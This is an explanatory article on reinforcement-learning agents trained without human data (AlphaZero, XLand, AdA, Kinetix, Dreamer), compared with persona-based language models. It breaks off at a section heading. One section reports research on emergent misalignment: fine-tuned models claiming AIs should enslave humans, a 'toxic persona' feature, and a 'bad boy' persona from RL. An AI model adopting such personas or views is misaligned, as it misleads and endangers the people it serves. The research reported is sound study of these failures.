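# General agents trained from scratch in simulated environments: capability and motives without human imitation

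## What makes an AI agent persona-free?

A general agent trained from scratch is an AI system that begins with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and learns to act in simulated worlds by trial and error, without human text or recordings of human actions. The main examples are DeepMind's XLand agents, which practised on a huge family of generated games, and the Dreamer agents, which learn inside their own model of a world. By contrast, developers first train the language models behind today's chat assistants to predict text that people wrote and only afterwards shape them into assistants, so human behaviour is in these models from the start.

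The contrast raises the questions of whether agents that never learned from people could match the best language models, and what such agents would want, having never learned to act like anybody. Both answers depend on exactly what a language model learns from people and what an agent trained from scratch lacks.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The agent is the system that observes and acts. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a chessboard with an opponent, a simulated room, or a video game. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation. A reward function, which people write by hand or train from human judgements, assigns a number called the reward to what happened. The agent's policy is the learned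 mapping from what it has observed to what it does. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights after each batch of experience.

Reward often comes late. A chess game may turn on a move that a player made thirty turns before the end. RL algorithms therefore judge behaviour by its discounted return, which adds up all the rewards that follow and gives less weight to distant ones:

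G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it will get from a given situation if it keeps to its current policy. With a good value function, training can reinforce a move that leads to a promising position long before any reward arrives.

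An agent in a maze might receive a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else. Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that with a discount factor γ of 0.99, this reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route is better. If a second exit gives a reward of 2 but lies 60 steps away, its return is 2 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 1.09, and the best policy ignores the nearer exit. With γ = 0.95, the near exit is worth 0.46 and the far one 0.09, so the best policy takes the near exit, although the maze and rewards haven't changed. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a discount factor of 0.99 amounts to planning over about 100 steps and one of 0.95 to planning over about 20, so an agent's patience depends partly on a number that someone chose.

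### Learning from text

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the network receives the opening of a document, and training adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the text that came next. The training data is an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. Predicting human writing well therefore requires simulating many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones, and the robots and computers of science fiction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona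 more narrowly as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour.

A freshly pretrained model can already play a rudimentary assistant. A developer writes a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then improves those lines, partly with examples of good conversations and partly with RL that rewards the replies the developer prefers. Chat assistants are therefore also trained with RL, but it starts from weights that already encode a great deal of human writing.

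The persona selection model is the hypothesis that post-training leaves this basic arrangement in place. Under this hypothesis, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from among those the network learned in pretraining, and that character's traits explain most of what the AI assistant does. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, going back to 2022, and contribute a name, a clear statement and a survey of the evidence.

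Some of the best evidence comes from an unexpected result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user had not requested. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Its replies to harmless questions included claims that AIs should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user openly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, training on the same code produced no similar effect. This difference fits better with training shifting the model's representation of who is speaking than with training only teaching a habit of writing bad code. Adding security holes without telling the user suggests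 malice, while supplying them on request does not.

A sceptic can reply that the persona selection model could also have explained the result if the trained model had stayed benign, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers who wish nobody harm. The objection has some force against this one experiment, but less against another finding that Marks and colleagues report. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as somebody in the nineteenth century would.

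Stronger evidence comes from inside the networks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Amplifying the strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature becomes active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four models with public weights. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of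 up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with RL alone, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. Some of the resulting models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number, so the models could not have copied the persona from it. The researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

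The helpful Assistant seems to have a similar origin. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps a "persona space" inside several models by recording their internal activity as they play different characters. It finds that the main direction of variation separates the Assistant from the other characters. Marks and colleagues note that the same direction exists in these models before post-training, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

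Personas may not explain everything a language model does. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred states about. They leave open whether all the agency in an AI assistant belongs to the Assistant character. On one view, the network is neutral and runs the character as a computer runs a program. On the opposite view, called the "shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

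One of their experiments fits neither extreme. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the user's words. It assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many such trials, the pretrained version of the same model typically stayed near 50%. Either the Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own turns or the network had acquired preferences of its own, and the experiment cannot show which. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that longer post-training might make models less persona-like.

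### AlphaZero

Non-persona agency is goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any simulated character, and it is simpler to look for it in a network that has no characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of networks that started from random weights and learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go through RL with no human demonstrations. Such networks have no pretraining to draw personas from, so they conclude that this agency cannot be persona-like.

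The system they have in mind is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no other knowledge of how to play. Its network takes in a board position and puts out p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end. In the vocabulary of RL, p is a policy and v is a value function. Before every move a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations, with p to suggest which moves deserve attention and v to judge the positions they lead to. The search yields its own set of move probabilities, π, and AlphaZero picks its move from these. It plays both sides. When the game is over, the rules fix the reward z at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights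 θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises estimates that missed the actual result. The term with the logarithm is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights from growing large. AlphaZero therefore learns by copying a player, but that player is AlphaZero itself, aided by search. As the network improves, the search it guides also improves, which gives the network better move probabilities to copy.

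AlphaZero played at random at first. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that training for the final evaluation took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 155 and lost six. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

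AlphaZero fits this description of agency well. It favours positions that lead to wins, looks ahead to the consequences of its moves, and keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve openings most popular among human players. It had never trained on human games, so these resemblances must come from chess itself, which rewards some of the same habits in any strong player. Behaviour that looks human is therefore weak evidence that a system learned it from humans. Other parts of AlphaZero's play looked strange to experts. In shogi, for example, it moved its king to the centre of the board, against accepted theory.

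AlphaZero is an imperfect example for two reasons. Part of its foresight comes from a search procedure that people wrote, so the trained network contains less of the agency than the argument of Marks and colleagues might suggest. AlphaZero is also extremely narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero shows that goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character behind it, but it gives very little idea of what such agency would look like in a system with broad abilities whose goals are not set by the rules of a board game.

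A persona-free agent is one whose goal-directed behaviour does not come from a simulated character. Training from scratch is the surest way to get one. It may not be the only way, because heavy RL could in principle produce some non-persona agency in a language model that can still simulate all its characters.

### Five kinds of human input

People still shaped AlphaZero by inventing the games it played, programming the rules and scoring a win as +1. Learning "without human data" can therefore mean several things, so it helps to separate five kinds of human input.

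| Human input | What people supply | AlphaZero | A text-only chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed tasks and physics | The world, its rules and what there is to do in it | Rules of chess, shogi and Go | Dialogues, coding problems and other exercises |
| Reward function | The score for what happens | +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game | Grades based on developers' or users' preferences |
| Recorded observations | Video or other records of what the world looks like | None | None |
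| Recorded actions | Records of what people did in given situations | None | Example replies, in the form of text |
| Text or a pretrained language model | Human writing, or a network that has learned from it | None | The bulk of the training data |

Designed tasks and physics determine what an agent can do, and the agent has to find out what it should do. A reward function also marks some outcomes as better than others, and people may even train it on their own judgements. But the agent receives only a score for something it has already done. The environment and the reward function can both influence an agent heavily without the agent ever observing a person act.

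Recorded actions do show a network how people act. Each record pairs a situation with what somebody did in it. A network that learns to predict the action from the situation can immediately serve as a policy, because sampling from its predictions produces behaviour much like that of the people in the records. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began this way, with moves from human games. Text works in the same manner on a far larger scale. A writer chose each word in a document given the words before it, so predicting the next word amounts to predicting what a person will do next. Training on recorded actions or text directly creates a human imitation prior, the tendency to act as people do that a model acquires by learning to predict or copy human behaviour.

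The prior can survive extensive later RL. RL can strengthen only behaviour that an agent sometimes tries, and the agent's starting policy determines what it tries. Marks and colleagues add that deep learning probably favours adapting a network's existing mechanisms over building new ones, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to different uses across the vertebrates. The order of training may therefore matter. How human data would affect an agent that had already learned to act without it is a separate question.

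An agent inherits a pretrained language model's prior outright if the model supplies the agent's starting weights or picks its actions. If the model only invents tasks or scores the results, the agent gets human ideas about what is worth doing but no example of a human doing it.

Video is a disputed case. A recording of waves or falling blocks contains no behaviour to imitate, and a network that learns to predict the next frame learns something about physics. But much video shows people. To predict the next frame when a hand reaches towards a cup, a network has to predict what the person will do, and footage of a video game reveals the player's choices even when nobody recorded the button presses. Much depends on which part of the agent learns from the footage. A policy that learns to reproduce the behaviour on screen acquires a human imitation prior almost as surely as it would from recorded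 actions. If the footage trains only a world model, which predicts what an environment will do next given the agent's action, the model learns to predict people as part of the environment, and the agent still has to learn from reward what to do among them.

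## How did DeepMind's XLand agents learn to play games they had never seen?

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game. In 2021 DeepMind tried to train a single agent to play an enormous family of games, again starting from random weights and with no human play to copy. The games take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world where simple figures run about, carry objects and get in each other's way. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) found that their agent could score points in games it had not trained on, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. They used a form of open-ended training, in which the tasks keep changing so that the agent always has something new to learn.

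### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and up to two co-players. The world is the physical starting position. A program lays tiles on a grid to form floors at different heights, with ramps between them, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a grid of only nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts.

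The program gives each player a goal written in a small logical language. Its basic units are relations that are true or false at any moment: one thing is near another, an object is on a certain floor, a player sees or holds something. The program can negate a relation, join several with "and" to form an option, and join several options with "or" to form the goal. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. Capture the flag needs a few more relations, which require cubes to be on one player's floor and not on the other's.

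The co-players are other agents with their own goals, and no player can see another's goal. What the co-players do can change which plan is good. If the agent and a rival each want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere, the agent should take the yellow one when the rival takes the purple one. If the rival instead hunts the agent with the tagging gadget, the agent may need to hide first.

At every step a player receives a reward of 1 if its goal is true at that moment and 0 if it isn't. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when relation j of option i is true and 0 when it is false, the reward is

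r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

The minimum means that an option counts only when all its relations are true, and the maximum means that one such option is enough. Stooke and colleagues give this example of a goal:

- **Option 1:** hold a purple sphere, and be near a yellow sphere; or
- **Option 2:** be near a yellow sphere, and see an opponent, who is not holding the yellow sphere.

Suppose the agent picks up the purple sphere at step 200. The yellow sphere is still far away, so the relations in option 1 have the values 1 and 0. Their minimum is 0, so the agent earns nothing. At step 300 it reaches the yellow sphere and starts earning 1 per step. At step 500 the opponent arrives and tags the purple sphere out of the agent's grasp. Option 1 fails, but the agent is standing by the yellow sphere with the opponent in view, so option 2 keeps the reward at 1. At step 600 the opponent grabs the yellow sphere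 and leaves, and the reward falls to 0. If nothing else changes, the agent finishes with 300 of a possible 900 points, before discounting. It would have scored more by reaching the yellow sphere sooner or defending it.

### What the agent receives

At each step the agent receives a first-person image, readings about whatever it is holding, and a coded version of its goal. Because it takes its goal as an input and is rewarded for reaching it, it is called a goal-conditioned agent. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's weights, but the agent doesn't receive the reward as an input, so during play it has to work out from what it sees whether its goal is currently true.

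The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Stooke and colleagues added a component that separately estimates the reward from pursuing each option in the goal and directs the network towards the most promising one. In one test, the goal offered three options, and the agent first headed for the one that required a black pyramid on an orange floor. When a yellow sphere came into view, the estimated value of another option, putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, jumped at once, and the agent changed course.

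### Keeping the tasks at the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent very little. If it already succeeds, there is little to improve, and if it never earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce. The XLand system therefore tests each proposed task first. The current agent plays ten episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it passes three checks:

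1. The agent seldom gets a high score on it already.
2. The agent usually does better than the random policy.
3. The random policy does badly.

With one possible setting of the thresholds, the system would discard any task on which the agent scored more than 450 points in at least one of its ten episodes. Another setting would keep a task only if the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 points in every episode. This second check removes tasks that are too hard, since an agent that does no better than chance has not yet found any behavior it can improve on.

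Thresholds that help a beginner can hold back a more skilled agent, so they have to change too. DeepMind used population-based training, in which several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. The system periodically compares the agents, and when one is clearly better than another, it replaces the worse agent with a copy that has the better agent's weights and slightly altered thresholds.

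Raw scores are hard to compare across XLand games, because an agent that starts beside the sphere it needs can earn almost 900 points, while an excellent performance in a hard contest may earn far fewer. An average would mostly reflect the high-scoring tasks and could hide complete failure on others. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score in each game by the best score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve. They then ranked these normalised scores from worst to best and recorded the value at each percentile from 0 to 50. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more. If agent A scores 0% at the tenth percentile and 90% at the median, and agent B scores 30% and 60%, neither is better. Because the percentiles stop at the median, an agent cannot rank higher just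 by excelling at a minority of games.

DeepMind also trained five successive generations of agents. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next, whose members learned partly by matching its action probabilities, a technique called distillation. Distillation is a kind of imitation, but it introduced no human behaviour because the teachers had also learned from scratch. Each generation's best agent also joined the pool of co-players, which at the start contained only a player that stood still and one that moved at random.

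The first two generations of agents earned reward by making their goal true, then by making it false again, and so on. This encouraged them to explore. The ordinary reward, by contrast, discourages an agent that cannot see its score from touching anything, because the agent risks losing points whenever it disturbs the world. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the ordinary reward.

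According to DeepMind's 2021 announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. At XLand's normal speed of 900 steps in two minutes, that is roughly 850 years of play.

How tasks were chosen mattered at least as much as the amount of practice. In one experiment, Stooke and colleagues removed or simplified parts of the system one after another. Removing population-based training cut performance by about 20%, replacing the goal component with a simpler network cut it by about another 30%, and removing the task filter then cut it by about 65%. In the earliest stage of training, agents that had neither the filter nor the reward for changing things learned nothing useful.

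### What the XLand agents could and could not do

The main test used 1,678 combinations of worlds and games that were absent from training, each with seven sets of co-players. After two generations, the best agent earned at least one point in 91% of the tasks, but its normalised score was only 23% at the tenth percentile and 79% at the median. By the fifth generation, the best agent earned at least one point in 95% of the tasks, and its normalised score was 82% at the tenth percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against the best play by earlier agents, not perfect play.

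Nearly all the remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for a person, for example because they required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold something. DeepMind could therefore announce that the agents took part in every task a human could solve. Taking part required only one rewarded step out of 900, so the score at the tenth percentile is better evidence of broad competence.

DeepMind's staff also designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. In capture the flag, the best fourth-generation agent could find the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way home. Its fifth-generation successor usually brought the cube back. In hide and seek, the fifth-generation agent ran up a ramp and kept the platform between itself and the seeker.

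These games were new to the agents, but they used the same controls, physics and list of possible relations as the training games, which had included goals such as seeing another player. The agents had learned to combine these elements in new ways. That is much more than AlphaZero could do, though still far short of coping with an arbitrary new environment.

Some of the agents' behaviour was still inventive. In one test, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that the world generator never produced in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place, and walked up it. In another test, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, pausing to look at the result, and stopped once the arrangement was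 right. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although it had never received the reward as an input.

DeepMind also noticed that, in a version of the game of chicken, the agent became more cooperative towards copies of itself as training went on, and tended to dominate weaker, earlier versions of itself. DeepMind warns against reading too much intention into any of this, because the behaviours often look accidental even though they recur.

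When a chasm separated the agent from its target, it walked in and got stuck, though it could have built a bridge. No world in training had contained a pit without a way out. The agent also failed when it needed several ramps in a row. In another task, the co-player was programmed to follow the agent, which only had to lead it to a certain floor. The agent never discovered this because it did not experiment with the co-player's behaviour as it did with cubes.

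About half an hour of further training on each task, or 100 million steps, raised the general agent's score on a selection of the hand-designed tasks from 39% of the maximum to 77%. A new agent trained for the same half hour scored 9% and usually earned no reward. With the extra training, the general agent even learned to lead its follower to the right floor.

### Choosing tasks by regret

XLand's filter works, but it relies on several thresholds that the system must keep adjusting. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general rule. Its setup leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A "teacher" fills in these features to create levels, and a "student" trains on them. The problem is choosing the teacher's objective.

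It could choose at random, but random blocks seldom form an interesting maze. It could try to make the student's score as low as possible, but then the best move is to wall off the exit. Dennis and colleagues propose that it should look for the highest regret, which is the best achievable score on a level minus the score the student actually gets:

regret(π, θ) = maxπ′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ describes the level, π is the student's policy, π′ ranges over all possible policies, and U is the expected return. Consider a student with the following scores in four mazes:

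| Maze | Best achievable score | Student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding corridors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long detour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Exit walled off | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A teacher that selects mazes for low scores picks the one with no exit, where the student can learn nothing, whereas one that selects for high regret picks the winding corridors. Once practice has raised the student's score in the corridors to 0.8, the regret falls to 0.1, and the teacher switches to the long detour, which now has the highest regret. The lessons get harder as the student improves, without anybody setting a schedule.

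Dennis and colleagues also proved that a policy that minimises its worst-case regret will succeed on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do this and that success and failure are clearly separate outcomes.

The best achievable score isn't known in advance, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second student, called the antagonist, which is allied with the teacher. The teacher's reward is the difference between the antagonist's best score and the first student's average. If the antagonist scores 0.7 in the winding corridors and the first student averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.5. This is lower than the true value but still enough to reward the teacher for proposing the maze. When the exit is walled off, both students score 0 and the teacher gets no reward. In their maze experiments, students trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than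 students trained on random or deliberately difficult ones.

### AdA and learning within a few attempts

DeepMind trained its next agent, AdA ("Adaptive Agent"), on a harder kind of game and used an estimate of regret to choose its tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with production rules. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere coming near a black cube, those objects vanish and others appear. Some rules destroy objects the player needs, and the game often hides all or part of a rule. The expanded space contains at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

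Because some rules are hidden, AdA's first attempt at a task often has to be an experiment. AdA therefore trained on episodes of one to six attempts at the same task. The world resets between attempts but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can use what it found out in earlier attempts. It does this without changing its weights. Ordinary RL had already adjusted them, over billions of steps, until the network could learn quickly using its memory. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. Unlike its predecessors, AdA also receives its latest reward as an input, so it can tell which experiments worked.

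In one test task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right pair of objects comes together, and another destroys objects that the player needs. With one or two attempts, AdA tries out combinations and either solves the task or reaches a dead end. With more attempts, it goes to the correct pair and wastes less movement each time. After eight attempts, it scores almost as well as a version trained on the test tasks.

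AdA's curriculum keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. AdA trains only on tasks from the archive, and a newly sampled task can displace the one with the lowest estimate. There is no antagonist. The system measures how far AdA's prediction of future reward is from what happens one step later:

|rₜ + γv(next situation) − v(current situation)|

A large error suggests that AdA still has something to learn. Bauer and colleagues count only the error in the last attempt, because mistakes in earlier attempts may be part of sensible exploration. This curriculum worked much better than choosing tasks at random. It also beat an updated version of the 2021 filter, especially when AdA had many attempts.

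To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players, taught them the controls and rules in 23 practice tasks, and had them play 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not seen. Both AdA and the people improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as they did. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, a requirement that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because the controls were too fiddly for them.

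The "human timescale" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in the same kind of world, while the human players had everyday experience and about two dozen practice tasks. The players also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The experiment still shows that RL from random weights can produce an agent that learns new rules within minutes, an ability more often associated with large language models.

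Bauer and colleagues varied the main part of AdA's network from 6 million to 265 million weights and found that performance rose with size, approximately following a power law. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks and when AdA had several attempts. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, and helped the larger network more. A longer memory had a similar effect. After training with up to 24 attempts per task, AdA kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour.

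Two problems complicate scaling such agents the way developers have scaled language models. First, the largest network was not always the best use of a given amount of computing. Second, when trained from random weights, the largest network, with 265 million weights, did worse than one with 23 million. It did better only after spending its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a smaller, already trained agent. Bauer and colleagues suspect that large networks form poor internal representations early in training and have trouble getting rid of them.

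### Kinetix and the search for better curricula

XLand's source code is not public, so other researchers have had to build their own worlds. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast two-dimensional simulator with circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. A program can combine these parts into a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that must jump a gap. In every task, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch anything red. The agent receives +1 for success and −1 for hitting red, plus a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

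The researchers trained a separate agent for each of three level sizes. Each agent practised on randomly generated levels of its size for 5 billion steps, then attempted levels of the same size that people had designed. There were 74 of these test levels in total. The agent for small levels solved most of its test levels without further training, and the agent for medium levels solved some. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, partly because complicated random levels are more often impossible to solve, and the agent learns nothing from those.

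Broad practice helped on one of the large levels, where a car must first drive away from its target to gather speed for a jump, losing reward as it does so. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent for large levels had never seen this one but succeeded about 5% of the time. This gave RL some successes to reinforce, and a little further training made the agent reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this is exceptional, as it happened on only two of the 74 levels. More commonly, a general agent learned a new level faster than an agent with no earlier training.

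Matthews and colleagues also tried AdA's kind of curriculum and found it no better than random sampling. *No Regrets* (2024) offers an explanation. In its experiments with simulated robot navigation, an artificial method with access to nearly exact regret performed very well, while methods using the usual estimates of regret did not. This suggests that the theory is sound but the estimates are poor. The paper recommends replacing them with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. Learnability is 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

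Matthews and colleagues adopted this measure for Kinetix. The measure automatically discards impossible levels, but it needs a clear line between success and failure. It also ignores solvable levels that the student has never solved, where regret may be greatest.

Estimated regret probably worked for AdA because XLand's generator creates a chain of rules that leads to the goal, so a task that looks difficult usually has a solution. A random collection of shapes and motors often has none, and with a crude estimate of regret, an impossible task can look like one the agent could learn from.

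Researchers have continued to work on how to choose training tasks. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate of regret that identifies difficult levels more reliably, and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback as it learns. Together these beat earlier methods, particularly in larger environments. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give the teacher a compact description of what the student can do, so that the teacher needs fewer trials to choose suitable levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and levels, much as XLand pairs games with worlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret.

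Other work applies these methods to systems that learn from people. *SPADE* (2026), which has its own regret measure based on hints, describes OMNI, a system that uses pretrained models to judge which proposed tasks are interesting. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model much as DeepMind trained AdA, with repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, and tests it on others such as Mastermind. Because that model had already learned to imitate humans in pretraining, its results are weak evidence of what agents can learn from scratch.

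### Where people come in

XLand's agents and AdA had two of the five kinds of human input in training: designed tasks and physics, and a reward function. DeepMind emphasises that the 2021 agents needed no data from human players. The agents never learned to read, although DeepMind's announcement mentions a "text description" of the goal. Bauer and colleagues explain that AdA gets its goal as six numbers, which stand for the relation, whether it is negated, and the shape and colour of two objects. Kinetix agents also learned from designed tasks and a reward function alone.

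Although AdA's training included no demonstrations, it could make use of one. In one experiment, an expert version of the agent controlled AdA's body during the first attempt while AdA watched from its own point of view. AdA then did better than it would have without help, though not as well as the expert. Early tests with human demonstrators succeeded on some tasks. An agent trained from scratch can therefore learn something from watching a person without having a general tendency to behave like one.

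People influenced these agents most through the program that generated their tasks. The 2021 agent walked into the chasm because its task generator never made inescapable pits, and AdA could not use one object to move another because its games almost never required it. Broader abilities would require a wider range of worlds, which people would have to program or a machine would have to learn to produce.

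## How do Dreamer agents learn inside a model of their world?

Each of DeepMind's final XLand agents took all 200 billion of its practice steps in the simulator. The Dreamer agents, a series that Danijar Hafner developed with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, need far less contact with their environment because they practise mostly inside a world model. Unlike AlphaZero, which looked ahead using rules that people had programmed, a Dreamer agent has to learn how its world works.

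Two versions of Dreamer have collected diamonds in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. DreamerV3 learned from its own play, while Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing, so only DreamerV3's result shows what an agent can do when it starts from scratch.

### The training loop

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, has a world model, a policy and a value function, and trains all three at the same time. Training repeats four steps:

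1. The policy acts in the environment. The system stores each observation, action and reward, and notes whether the episode continued.
2. The system draws short recordings from this store and trains the world model to predict them.
3. Starting from situations in those recordings, the policy and the world model generate imagined sequences about 15 steps long. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the situation and reward that follow, the policy chooses again, and so on. Training uses these sequences to improve the policy and the value function.
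4. The improved policy goes back to the environment and collects new experience.

The last step corrects errors in the world model. Hafner told the podcast TalkRL that fresh data served to "patch holes in the world model". Errors can build up over an imagined sequence, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that they can distort what the policy learns. For example, if the model wrongly predicts a reward for jumping into lava, the policy will learn to jump. When the agent then jumps in the real game, the system records the result, and the next round of training corrects the prediction.

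### How the world model learns

An encoder compresses each observation xₜ into a short code zₜ. A recurrent network updates a memory hₜ at every step from the previous memory, code and action. The memory and code together form sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ), the model's summary of the current situation. From this summary, the model predicts the observation, the reward rₜ, and a flag cₜ that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

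An imagined sequence contains no observations to encode, so the model also learns to predict each code from its memory alone. During imagination, this prediction replaces the encoder's output. The model doesn't need to generate images, so practice takes little compute.

Training adjusts the model to reduce

L = Lpred + Ldyn + 0.1 · Lrep

The first term measures how badly the model predicted what the agent recorded:

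Lpred = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

When an episode continues, the last part adds 0.11 to the loss if the model assigned continuation a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

The other two terms compare q, the encoder's probabilities for the code after it receives the observation, with p, the guess from memory. Both have the value

max(1, KL[q ‖ p])

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ldyn changes the guess to match the encoder's output. Lrep changes the encoder so that its codes become easier to guess, and has a small weight because the easiest code to guess is one that contains no information. The maximum serves the same purpose: once the mismatch falls below 1, neither term pushes any further.

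### One imagined sequence

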